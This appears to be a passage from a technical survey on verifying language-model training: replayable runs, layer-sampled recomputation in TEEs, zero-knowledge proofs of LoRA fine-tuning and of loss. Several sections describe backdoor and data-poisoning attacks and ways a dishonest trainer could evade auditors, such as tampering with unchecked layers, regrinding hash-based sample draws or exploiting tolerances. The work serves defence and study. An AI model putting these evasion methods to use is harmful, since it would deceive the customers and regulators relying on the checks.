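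Because of the backdoor result, *OPEN-1B* gives up on statistical tests and makes every training step replayable bit for bit. Its 1.6-billion-parameter model trained about a fifth as fast as it would have with ordinary optimised software. Checking every step means repeating the whole training run. The project hopes to divide this work among many volunteers, which is possible only because all the data and checkpoints are public.

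Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training text during the run. Nobody can therefore hash the whole dataset beforehand and derive an order from it. The protocol does allow for data that arrive in several parts, with a new seed for each, but each part must be large enough that the trainer cannot search through the possible orders for a convenient one. The lack of coverage matters more now than it did in 2023, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and to act as agents.

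### Re-running only the last layers

*PoTS* (Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) tests for undeclared data more directly. After each training step, an auditor repeats the step on the declared batch but updates only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into next-token predictions. If the trainer secretly used other examples, the trainer's last layer should differ from the auditor's by more than the usual numerical noise.

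The auditor still has to run the batch through the whole model but can skip most of the backward pass. At best, this made a check three times as fast as the training step. Checking every step would take at least a third of the training time, far more than the 1.3% for memorization tests, but it would let the auditor stop a bad run at the step where the tampering begins.

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and replaced part of a batch with examples that plant a backdoor. In one version, a trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests. With a tenth of the batch poisoned, the trigger worked 16% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. With a quarter poisoned, it worked 69% to 88% of the time. Checking the last layer revealed the smaller attack in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, on which the smaller attack worked best,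 the deviation became clear only when half the batch was poisoned. Including a few more layers in the check largely solved this problem.

The check also detected when a trainer secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps before reporting. But it became less reliable when the auditor checked several steps at once, because errors build up while the earlier layers stay frozen. It therefore needs a checkpoint after every step, which is impractical for a large model unless the auditor works alongside the trainer. It needs matching hardware too, and it does not suit low-rank fine-tuning, which normally leaves the last layer unchanged.

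The design has two further gaps. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered over a whole pre-training run, a batch might contain one or none, which is much less than a poisoned tenth. The auditor also takes the earlier layers from the trainer's checkpoints without recomputing them, so a trainer who edits only those layers will pass this step's comparison. The trainer will pass the next one too, because the auditor starts it from the edited weights.

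### What a committed dataset leaves open

Even if a verifier has established that a model trained only on one committed dataset, it still has to find out what that dataset contains. The link between batches and dataset can also be incomplete. The ReplayAudit prototype, for instance, checks that each batch matches its recorded hash and position, but Xia and colleagues did not implement the proof that the batch belongs to the client's dataset. Their work also does not cover harmful data that the trainer has properly committed. If a trainer puts 250 poisoned documents into the declared files, its declaration is still accurate, and every check of the run will confirm it.

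The verifier can search the files, but it needs to know what to look for. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of the run that lets a verifier check whether a given text was used in training. A verifier with access to the model but not the training data can check only that the test questions were left out of training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that people disagree about what it means for a text to be in the data. A verifier that searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations, which may be what a copyright owner cares about.

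A hash also doesn't show where a text came from. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists what a developer would have to record for each part of a dataset, including its sources, collection method, licence and filters. Some proofs of fine-tuning can tie such a record to the training, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does with quotas for different kinds of data, but they don't show that the entries are true, so someone has to vouch for them separately.

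It is especially hard to tell whether another model wrote the data. A developer might want to hide this because it copied a competitor's model, or because the computing used to generate the text does not appear in its own run. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) describes a test of whether an image classifier was trained on a particular generator's output. The test still worked when half of the training images were real, but the verifier must already suspect that generator and have access to it. A developer can also have a model rewrite text documents before training on them. According to *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026), standard tests for whether the original documents were used can then fail, because the trained model no longer predicts those documents better than texts that played no part in its training.

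## Checking selected layers instead of the whole model

The auditor in PoTS re-runs only a model's last layer, so a trainer can tamper with the layers below it. If the trainer commits to the numbers that pass between layers as well as the weights, a verifier can check any layer the same way and choose which layers to check at random.

### Where a model can be cut

Let h₀ be the numbers that enter the first layer, and hₗ the numbers that leave layer l, called its activations. A layer needs only the previous layer's activations and its own weights:

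hₗ = fₗ(hₗ₋₁; Wₗ)

Suppose the trainer has published hashes of h₃, h₄ and W₄. To check layer 4, the verifier obtains all three, compares them with their hashes, computes f₄(h₃; W₄) and sees whether the result is h₄. This doesn't show that h₃ was correct, but h₃ is also the output of layer 3. Since the trainer has published only one hash for h₃, a check of layer 3 tests the same numbers. If every layer passes and h₀ matches the declared input, then h₁ is correct, so h₂ is too, and so on up to the output.

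Proofs of single layers combine in the same way. If the output is wrong, the record must first depart from the honest computation at some layer. To get past the verifier there, a cheater needs a false proof of that layer or two different openings of one commitment. *NanoZK* adds up the probabilities of these failures for a 32-layer model and gets a total of at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

Training also includes a backward pass. Let gₗ be the gradient of the loss with respect to hₗ. Layer l receives gₗ from the layer above and uses it to compute both gₗ₋₁, which it passes down, and the gradient for its own weights. The optimizer then updates the layer's weights and optimizer state. To check one layer in one step, the verifier therefore needs hₗ₋₁ from the layer below, gₗ from the layer above, and the layer's weights and optimizer state from the previous step. The last layer's gradient comes directly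 from the loss, so the trainer must also commit to the labels, which for a language model are the actual next tokens.

A layer is harder to check on its own when its update depends on the whole model. For example, many trainers shrink all gradients whenever their combined size exceeds a cap. A verifier checking one layer then needs that combined size, and has to confirm it using the committed sizes of the other layers' gradients.

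Large runs often split the model between layers anyway. In pipeline parallelism, different machines hold different groups of layers and send each other activations and gradients. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted machines at these boundaries to protect training that strangers carry out together over the internet. The trusted machines keep running averages of the activations and gradients that pass through and flag any worker whose output strays too far from them, without recomputing anything. An error from an early layer may look abnormal only several layers later, so the system also has to avoid blaming honest workers further along.

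In runs with up to 176 workers, the system caught the most damaging attacks most often, while weaker ones could go undetected. That may be enough against sabotage. But a trainer who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so its activations may not look unusual. Recomputing a layer is a stricter test, and it checks each layer using only the input that layer actually received.

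### AFTUNE's grid of blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning in the cloud, where a customer supplies the data and settings and a company trains its own secret model on them. The paper's system, AFTUNE, checks the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that keeps a program and its data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The TEE can also sign a statement of which program it is running. The customer picks the parts to check, and the TEE in the company's data centre loads the weights, repeats the computation and reports only the result. The weights stay secret and the result is reliable as long as nobody breaks the chip's protection.

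Training the whole model inside a TEE would be simpler, but it took 31 times as long as normal training even for ViT-Large, a fairly small image model. The larger models did not fit in the TEE's 16 gigabytes of memory. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps.

For every step, the trainer hashes the activations and gradients at the lower and upper edges of each block. At the block's first and last step, it also hashes the weights and optimizer state of the layers inside. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the trainer hashes and stores those numbers only once. It doesn't need to record anything inside a block, because the TEE can recompute it. With L layers and T steps, and blocks that are B layers high, the trainer has to store

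checkpoints saved × (weights + optimizer state) + (L/B + 1) × T × (activations + gradients at one edge)

where L/B is rounded up.

To check a block, the TEE loads the starting weights and optimizer state and compares them with their hashes. For each step, it then runs the recorded input forward through the block's layers, runs the recorded gradient backward, and updates the weights. It compares every result with the record and allows a small tolerance, because its processor rounds differently from the GPUs that did the training.

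The trainer computes all these hashes itself, so the chain of blocks also needs fixed hashes that the trainer cannot choose to suit a particular customer. One is the hash of the base model, which the trainer has to publish before it signs any fine-tuning contract. The others are the customer's own hashes of the inputs and labels. Jin and colleagues write that hash matching alone rejects steps the trainer skipped, but this is true only if the trainer has no data that matches its hashes. If it invented activations and weights and hashed those, only the recomputation would expose it.

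The table shows what AFTUNE required for 2,048 training examples, processed in 128 steps, on two language models:

| Model | Block size (layers × steps) | Extra training time | Storage | TEE time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
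| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Most of the extra training time goes into hashing, although the GPU hashes many pieces of each array at once. On two image models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large, training took 25% to 83% longer. All these runs used a simple optimizer, SGD. AdamW is more common for language models and stores two extra numbers for every weight. With AdamW, the middle setting for Llama slowed training by 33% and needed 207 gigabytes, and each block took 83 seconds to check.

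In the middle setting, the Llama run has about 140 blocks. Checking them all would take nearly two hours of TEE time, while the GPUs finish the run in about a minute without AFTUNE. A 5% sample, or seven blocks, takes less than six minutes to check, and several TEEs can share the work.

Storage is a bigger obstacle to using this method for pre-training, because activations and gradients accumulate with every token. Llama-3.1-8B passes 4,096 numbers per token from layer to layer. At 2 bytes each, activations and gradients together take up about 16 kilobytes per token at each edge, or 160 kilobytes for ten edges. A run of a trillion tokens would produce about 160 petabytes. The trainer could keep only the hashes and recompute the rest on request, but it would have to be able to repeat its run bit for bit.

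### How block size affects detection

Jin and colleagues count the fewest blocks that each kind of cheating must affect, then apply the usual sampling formula. If the trainer skips a quarter of the steps in the Llama run, a quarter of the blocks are bad, and a 5% sample finds at least one 87% of the time. A trainer who changes a tenth of the weights at a single step is much harder to catch. These weights can all lie in one block of four layers, so a verifier who checks half of the blocks has only a 50% chance of finding the change. With blocks of two layers, the same change affects at least two blocks, and the chance rises to 75%.

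Smaller blocks help in this case because the change spans several layers. If the trainer can fit its change into one layer, only one block is bad whatever the block size, and the chance of detection equals the share of blocks that the verifier checks.

Some known backdoors require changes to only a few layers. Jin and colleagues planted two in Llama-3.1-8B by editing layers 7 to 10. When they recomputed the affected blocks, the results were far from the recorded values, so a sample that includes one of these blocks would expose the trainer.

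Jin and colleagues also looked for the smallest weight change that plants a backdoor, and found it was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences AFTUNE has to tolerate. But they made the whole change at once. The attack in *OVIG* built up a wrong answer over many steps and kept each segment's weights within the tolerance. AFTUNE also compares weights, but Jin and colleagues did not test it against this kind of attack.

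### Sampled proofs of single layers

Two other systems sample layers but use zero-knowledge proofs instead of a TEE. Both were built for inference, so using them for training would require adding proofs of the backward pass and the optimizer's update.

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a check designed for data markets, where a buyer runs a model on a seller's examples to find out how useful they would be. The party that runs part of the model commits to its weights, the inputs and all the activations. The other party then picks some of the inputs at random and, separately for each input, some of the layers. The first party must prove that it computed each chosen layer correctly for that input.

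Their worked example has 100 inputs and 10 layers, and the cheater falsifies one layer for each of 10 inputs. The verifier draws 25 inputs at random and checks six random layers for each, or 150 of the 1,000 layer computations. The cheater escapes only if the verifier misses the false layer in every falsified input it draws. The chance of catching the cheater is about 81%.

The verifier does less work because it checks only 15% of the computations, not because it draws layers separately. Checking all ten layers for 15 inputs would also take 150 computations, and would catch the cheater 82% of the time. The cheater still escapes about one time in five. The largest model in the experiments had 1.7 million parameters.

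In *NanoZK*'s partial audit, the verifier checks the proofs for only some layers but still confirms that all the commitments form a chain. The guarantee for each checked layer is as strong as in a full audit, but there is no guarantee for the other layers. If a provider falsifies one of 12 layers and the verifier checks three at random, it has a 25% chance of catching the falsified layer.

*NanoZK* points out that repeated audits raise this figure, and after ten it would be 94%. This reasoning applies to a provider who answers every query with a cheaper model, because each new answer gives the verifier another chance to catch the substitution. But a training run happens only once, so a second audit of the same transcript only enlarges the sample.

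*NanoZK* suggests deriving the choice of layers from a hash of the provider's commitments. The provider could retry until the draw misses the false layer, as with a draw based only on a Merkle root. If three of 12 layers are checked, this would take one or two attempts on average.

### Random blocks or whole steps

If a block is one layer in one step, a run with 100 layers and 10,000 steps has a million blocks. Suppose the trainer alters one layer in 1% of the steps. Then 100 blocks, or one in 10,000, are bad, but they spoil one step in every 100.

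If the verifier checks 299 whole steps, it catches the trainer 95% of the time. With 299 random blocks, the figure is only 3%, but those blocks take no more work than three whole steps. For the work of 299 steps, the verifier could check 29,900 random blocks, and it would then also catch the trainer 95% of the time. The table adds two other ways of cheating:

| Check | Work, in whole steps | One layer altered in 100 steps | All layers altered in 100 steps | All layers altered in one step |
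|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 random blocks | 3 | 3% | 95% | 3% |
| 299 whole steps | 299 | 95% | 95% | 3% |
| 29,900 random blocks | 299 | 95% | almost 100% | 95% |

Checking random blocks works at least as well as checking whole steps for the same amount of recomputation. It works much better when the trainer alters many layers in a few steps, for example by swapping in another model's weights halfway through the run. It has no advantage when the trainer alters only one layer.

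The table leaves out the work of preparing the blocks. The 29,900 random blocks fall in about 9,500 different steps, and the verifier needs the right weights, activations and gradients for each block. If the trainer has saved a checkpoint only every ten steps and discarded the activations, it has to repeat most of the run to recreate them. Checking 299 whole steps instead would require repeating only about 1,300 steps. This extra work can cancel the benefit of checking layers separately if the verifier re-runs the blocks on ordinary chips. The preparation hardly matters if the verifier wants proofs, since these take about 1,000 times as much computing as the blocks themselves.

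Checking layers separately also requires much less memory, which is why AFTUNE does it. Even when the verifier wants to check a whole step, a TEE or a prover may be able to handle only a few layers at a time.

### Always checking the same layers

If a verifier always checks only the last layers because they are closest to the model's output, a trainer who knows this can tamper with the earlier ones, as with PoTS. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so checking only the last eight would have missed both backdoors in layers 7 to 10.

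Checking the most important layers has the same weakness. *NanoZK* offers a ranking of layers by sensitivity, meaning how strongly the model's output depends on each layer's weights. On three language models, the top half of this ranking covered on average 9.6 percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than a random half. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), also a system for inference, ranks the layers by a statistic of their weights and checks the most critical ones.

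These rankings may help catch accidental faults. *NanoZK* tested its ranking by adding random noise to the weights, but a cheater chooses its changes deliberately. The cheater also has the weights, so it can compute the ranking and tamper with a layer the verifier will skip. *NanoZK* therefore presents the ranking as a way to save work and makes no security claim for it unless the choice of layers stays hidden. If all layers take equal work to check, choosing them uniformly at random gives the best worst-case chance of finding a single bad layer, for the same reason as with segments.

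*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a verifier that starts at one of the model's outputs and checks one randomly chosen neuron in every layer, rather than choosing which layers to check.

Jin and colleagues recommend that customers who worry about poisoned data partly fix their choice of blocks, concentrating on those that contain the first layers, where the data enter the model. The paper gives a 97.8% chance of detection when a tenth of the data are poisoned and the customer checks 10% of the blocks in this way. That seems to mean 10% of the whole grid, which is nearly all the first-layer blocks. In the Llama run, a tenth of the first-layer blocks would be only one or two out of 16, and two draws would find at least one of the two bad blocks about 24% of the time.

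A trainer who expects this strategy can also get around it. The trainer runs the first block honestly on the declared text, then feeds the second block activations from a poisoned text. The first block passes the check, but most of the model trains on the poisoned text. The false computations are in the second block and in the last one, where the labels enter. Jin and colleagues rely on the trainer not knowing the customer's priorities, but the trainer can read the same advice. It would be safer to use only part of the sample for the first layers and draw the rest from the whole grid.

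If the customer starts checking before training ends, the company can also watch when the TEE runs and learn which blocks the customer tends to choose. Jin and colleagues therefore prefer to start checking after the company has committed to the whole run.

A fixed choice of layers is legitimate when the declared procedure trains only some of them. If fine-tuning changes only the last four layers, the verifier can compare a hash of the frozen weights before and after the run to confirm that none of them changed. Training doesn't need gradients below the last four layers, so the verifier can limit its checks of weight updates to those four.

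A verifier that checks only the trained layers still has to check the activations that enter them, since the trainer could feed in numbers that don't come from the declared text. This is easier than usual because the frozen layers always turn the same text into the same activations. The trainer can compute these activations and commit to them once, even if the run goes through the data many times, and the verifier can test a random sample against the original model.

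If the frozen layers lie above the trained ones, gradients still pass down through them, so the verifier has to check their backward pass too. The same applies to low-rank fine-tuning, because its add-ons, called adapters, are usually spread through the whole model.

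## Proving only the fine-tuning stage or only the final model

Fine-tuning usually takes far fewer steps than the training before it, so a proof that covers only this stage needs much less computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used fine-tuning method, also leaves almost all of the model's weights unchanged. Researchers have built provers for LoRA fine-tuning on models with billions of parameters. Other researchers leave out the training steps and prove only a property of the finished model.

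### How few weights LoRA changes

A language model spends most of its arithmetic multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. With LoRA, the trainer freezes such a matrix W and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices B and A. An input x then gives the output

y = (W + BA)x

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. W has m × n weights, while the adapter has only r × (m + n). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million frozen weights in W. A trainer who puts one such adapter in each of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model trains about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03% of the model.

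Training only the adapters also shrinks the record of the run. The optimizer AdamW stores 14 billion extra numbers if all the weights change, but only 4.2 million when only the adapters do. In 32-bit precision, a full checkpoint of the adapters and their optimizer state takes up about 25 megabytes, which is small enough to save after every step.

The computation that leads up to each update shrinks much less. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. For a single token, the gradients for the adapter's two matrices are

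for B: g(Ax)ᵀ

for A: (Bᵀg)xᵀ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. These two products take little work, but x comes from running the text through all the layers below, and g comes from passing the error back through all the layers above. If the proof covered only the two formulas, the trainer could make up x and g and move the adapter wherever it liked. The prover therefore has to prove the forward pass through the frozen model, and also the backward pass down to the lowest adapter.

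With LoRA, the trainer avoids computing gradients for the frozen weights. An ordinary training step spends about a third of its arithmetic on the forward pass, a third on passing gradients between layers, and a third on the gradients of the weights. LoRA removes most of the last third, so a step that trains 0.03% of the weights still takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of a step that trains all of them.

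### What VeriLoRA proves, and how long it takes

In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first prover for fine-tuning large language models. It proves that the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter updates were computed correctly. Each layer has one adapter, on the "value" matrix, which determines what information a token contributes when other tokens attend to it.

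Most of the proof concerns matrix multiplication. Suppose a trainer claims that multiplying two large matrices P and Q gives R. Repeating the multiplication would be slow, but a verifier can pick a random list of numbers v and compare P(Qv) with Rv. This takes far less work, and a wrong R will almost certainly fail the check. VeriLoRA uses a similar but more elaborate method, the sumcheck protocol. It reduces a claim about whole matrices to a claim about a few values at a random point, which the prover then opens from its commitments without revealing the matrices.

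Exponentials and similar functions need another method, because a proof system can only add and multiply. The prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. For softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, a table covering every possible input would be far too large. VeriLoRA splits each input into five digits, looks up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiplies the results. This works because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

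On a single A100 chip, VeriLoRA took 122 seconds to prove a fine-tuning step for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for OPT-13B, which has 13 billion. These are the step times that Xia and colleagues quote in their survey. Committing to the weights took another 156 seconds for the smaller model and 554 for the larger, but the trainer can reuse the commitment to the frozen weights for later steps. Verification took less than four seconds. Nearly all the proving time was spent on the forward and backward passes, and proving the adapter update took only a fraction of a second.

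Liao and colleagues describe the prover as about three orders of magnitude slower than training without a proof, the same factor as in the survey. Their timings suggest a smaller factor. An ordinary step of the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds, and the proof took 137 times as long. However, each step used only one training example, which leaves much of the chip idle, so the factor would be higher compared with efficient training on large batches.

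For a run of 1,000 steps on OPT-13B, the proving time would be

1,000 × 249.38 seconds ≈ 69 hours

plus nine minutes for the commitment. This assumes that every step takes as long to prove as the measured one, that each uses a single example, and that one chip proves them in sequence. It also assumes adapters on the value matrices only and the simple update rule in VeriLoRA, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient and keeps no optimizer state. Most fine-tuning uses larger batches. If the proving time grew in proportion, batches of 16 examples would take 46 days.

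More chips would shorten the wait, because once the training is over, the prover has the inputs of every step and can prove many steps at once. With 100 chips, proving the run with single examples would take about 42 minutes. The trainer could also prove only a random sample of steps. Proving 29 steps would take two hours on one chip and would probably expose large-scale cheating, but would probably miss an isolated false step.

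VeriLoRA's protocol has no step that ties a batch to a particular dataset. The proof shows that the trainer computed the update correctly from some hidden batch, which could contain anything. (The authors called an earlier version *zkLoRA* (2025). The similarly named *ZKLoRA* (2025) addresses a different problem, which is to prove that someone has used a secret adapter correctly when running a model. It does not cover how the adapter came about.)

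### Tying each update to declared data

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that also covers the data. Before training, the trainer publishes three fingerprints: one of the starting model, one of the dataset, and one of the rules for the run, such as the learning rates and the rank of the adapters. The proof of each step is meant to show that

- every example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset;
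- the loss and the gradients follow the declared program, within a stated error;
- AdamW updated the adapters and its own running averages correctly.

Each proof also contains fingerprints of the model before and after the step, so the verifier can see that the steps form a chain. The system then combines the proofs by recursion, proving that other proofs are valid. Ten thousand separate proofs would total about 2.2 gigabytes and take about 76 seconds to check. The combined proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in less than 0.2 seconds.

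The rules can include quotas. Every example carries a committed label such as "medical" or "finance", and the proof shows that no category exceeded its limit. In the paper's example, an epoch may contain at most 600 medical items. A regulator can check this without seeing the texts, though it has to trust the labels. The trainer can draw the batches from a public random seed, so anyone can recompute the selection, or keep the selection secret and prove only that it obeys the rules. Keeping the selection secret made proving about 6% slower.

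The reported overhead is low. With texts of 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16 on a server with several GPUs. At rank 8, the proofs for 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, and combining them would take less than nine minutes. The arithmetic that makes training provable raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. The proofs correctly failed when the researchers secretly changed the learning rate or an AdamW setting.

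These times are far shorter than VeriLoRA's, although the declared batch has 64 examples instead of one. The paper doesn't name the model it fine-tuned or give its size, so the two are hard to compare. It is also puzzling that doubling the rank almost doubled the proving time, because the rank should hardly matter if the proof includes all the work of the frozen model. Even for matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, an adapter of rank 16 is only 3% of the size of the matrix beside it.

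The paper's formula for the size of a step's proof counts the trainable weights and the attention calculations but has no term for multiplying by the frozen matrices. The proof may take some of the frozen model's results as given. The system binds the activations to hashes, but a trainer could hash invented activations and use them to steer the adapters.

A trainer may also be able to exploit the error that the proof allows. According to the paper, each weight may differ from the exact result by a tolerance that includes the error allowed for softmax, 0.003 by default. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, which is often around 0.0001 for LoRA. If the tolerance applies to the weights, as the formula implies, a trainer could replace the honest update with one of its own choice up to 30 times as large. A limit this loose would not stop such attacks, though the paper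 argues that they fail because every step enforces the limit.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* considers that proving fine-tuning that changes all the weights would take too much computation, and includes only small parts of such updates. The paper expects that its design could handle training on human preferences with a different loss function, but reinforcement learning remains unsolved.

### Proving that a model is close to the optimum

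For some simple models, the training steps don't matter because every honest run ends in nearly the same place. Logistic regression, a basic method for sorting examples into two classes, is one of them if the loss includes a penalty for large weights. The loss then forms a single bowl with one lowest point, w*. The slope is zero at the bottom and grows by at least some fixed amount μ for every unit of distance from it. A prover who shows that the slope at the final weights w is small has therefore shown that w is close to the optimum:

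distance from w to w* ≤ (size of the gradient at w) / μ

If μ is 0.1 and the gradient has size 0.001, the weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. The prover has to compute only one gradient over the committed dataset, however many steps the training took. At the CCS security conference in 2025, cryptographers presented a proof based on this closeness to the optimum, which they called "optimum vicinity".

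When all honest training runs must end near the same optimum, proving that the final model is close to it can be stronger evidence than proving every step. A trainer who has to prove each step can still train with many random seeds and keep the result they like best. They gain little from trying many seeds if every honest run ends near the same point. Undeclared data or a planted change would also move the weights away from the optimum, and the proof would fail if they moved far enough. The proof still wouldn't show how much computing the trainer used.

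The argument doesn't apply to language models. Their loss has a vast number of low points, so a small gradient is weak evidence of which one the model has reached or how it got there. Developers also stop training long before the gradient vanishes. A proof about a finished language model therefore has to rely on something else, such as how well the model predicts text.

### Proving the loss of a finished model

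Liang and colleagues take this approach in zkLLMPoT. Despite its name, which stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, it proves a single evaluation of the finished model:

v = L(f(S; θ))

Here θ is the committed weights, f the model's forward pass, S a set of texts, L a loss function and v the claimed result. The order of events matters:

1. The auditor chooses the loss function and the range of results it will accept.
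2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves that the loss is v.

Because the trainer commits to the model before it sees the texts, it cannot tune the model to them. The auditor learns the loss but not the weights, and the trainer never has to show its training data. The proof contains no backward pass or weight updates, so the time it takes does not depend on the number of training steps.

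The main tests covered four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds on an A100, and checking took less than half a second. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving took 131 seconds, compared with VeriLoRA's 249 seconds for each training step. These are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the results, filling some gaps by interpolation, rather than timing complete proofs.

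Committing to the weights takes longer, about 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, but the trainer needs to do it only once per model. It takes about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model and, at the same rate, would take 14 to 16 hours for a 405-billion-parameter model.

Such a proof can support a claim about what a model is good at. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical papers lowered a model's loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could pick new papers and demand a loss below 1.1. The auditor would want to repeat the test with several texts, since 512 tokens are only about a page and one page may be unusually easy. A customer who cares only about performance may find this more useful than a proof of the training steps, because a perfectly executed run can still produce a poor model.

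But the proof contains no information about how the model became so good. Suppose one company trains a model on licensed papers and another steals a copy of the weights. Both can commit to the same θ and prove the same v. The statement being proved depends only on the weights, so no proof of it can show which company trained the model. For the same reason, it can't show whether the model learned from the declared data or from pirated books or a competitor's answers, or whether the training run stayed within a compute limit or exceeded it a hundredfold.

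It is also weak evidence of how the model behaves on other texts. If a backdoor responds to a phrase that isn't in the auditor's sample, the loss will look normal. The auditor can test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but only with the prompts it thinks of. Liang and colleagues also suggest treating a very low loss on one document as a sign that the model has memorised it. Hayes and colleagues found that even much stronger tests often fail to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text, which is a reason for caution.

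Some proofs about the result do refer to the data or to the starting model. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies how well a model generalises beyond a committed training set. When developers use it to check their own models for overfitting, it assumes that the training was honest. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, which first proves that committed weights resulted from training on a committed dataset and then lets auditors ask further questions about the weights and the data. Auditors can learn much more from it than from zkLLMPoT, but it requires the trainer to prove the training steps. According to Liang and colleagues, that takes 328 seconds per step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters.

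In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, Shang and Chen (2026) propose proving that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only by a change that is small overall, has a low rank, or affects only a few weights. This would expose a trainer who had secretly replaced the whole model, but not necessarily one who had planted a backdoor, because even a low-rank change can be harmful. Adapters, for example, are designed to change a model's behaviour with a low-rank update, and they can change it for the worse. If the base model is public and the trainer delivers the adapter as a separate file, the verifier can see the rank and size of the change without any proof.

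### What the base model can hide

A proof of fine-tuning starts from a fingerprint of the base model and takes that model as given. It does not show what data the base model was trained on, how much compute its training used, or whether someone planted a backdoor in it. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the base model's weights unchanged, including any that contain a backdoor. The adapters could in principle counteract the backdoor, but ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contain its trigger, so the training is unlikely to remove the behaviour.

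This matters less if the base is an openly published model. The verifier can compute the fingerprint from the published weights and compare it with the one in the proof. If the two match, the trainer cannot have substituted a specially prepared version. Anyone can also study the base for problems. It may still contain some, since publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data, but they are the same for everyone who uses it.

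A proof of the fine-tuning stage is usually enough for a customer checking a fine-tuning service, because the customer has chosen the base model and wants to know whether the service used all the data and ran all the steps. If the base model is secret, the service can publish the model's fingerprint before it takes on any customers, as in AFTUNE. Each customer then knows that the service started from the same model for everyone, but not what that model contains.

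Even so, if the base model is public and the data belong to the customer, there is nothing to hide, so the customer can check the work by re-running a sample of the training steps. This takes far less computing than proving them in zero knowledge, and OVIG's random re-runs were designed for such jobs. A proof is worth the extra computing when the verifier is not allowed to see the weights or the data, for instance when a hospital wants to show a regulator that it fine-tuned a model only on records it had permission to use.

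The stage the proof covers must also be the last one. A developer could prove that it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and then undo that training with a few more steps, unless the verifier checks that the model in use matches the proof's final fingerprint.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe rules on total training compute as increasingly common, but a proof of fine-tuning may cover almost none of that compute. If a 13-billion-parameter model trains on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, its pre-training takes about 2 × 10²² operations. A LoRA run of 1,000 steps, each on one text of 2,048 tokens, takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or one part in 200,000. Even with a perfect proof of that run, the regulator would have to trust the developer's account of the rest.

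A secret base model makes this worse, because the developer decides where the last stage begins. The developer could train a model with ten times the permitted compute, commit to the result as its "base model", and prove only a short fine-tuning run from there. The fingerprint would show that the base model did not change afterwards, but not how much compute was used to train it.

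## Estimated cost of sampled proofs for a frontier-scale run

The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers pre-training, which a proof of fine-tuning leaves out. The verifier picks some steps at random, then some operations within those steps, then a few thousand numbers within each operation, and the trainer proves that these numbers are correct. For a model with 405 billion parameters, they estimate that the proofs would cost in total about a third of a percent of a $100 million training budget.

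The design has not been built yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would put it in mid-2029.

### Commitments, an opening proof and challenges

Before training starts, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the starting weights, the dataset and a specification of the training step. The specification lists every operation, its size and precision, the random seeds, and the order in which the chips add numbers. The verifier sees only the specification's hash, so the model's architecture stays secret.

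During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step: the layer's input and output, and four results from inside the attention calculation. The trainer links all the roots into a chain, so it cannot change an earlier one later. Devices on the network cables also hash the data that machines send each other. Without these devices, all the evidence would come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The chips must run in a repeatable mode, because the trainer must later reproduce the exact numbers it committed to.

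At the start of the run, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one full step on them from the starting weights and proves that it followed the specification. This first proof, the "genesis proof", shows that the specification describes a program that runs, but it does not verify later steps.

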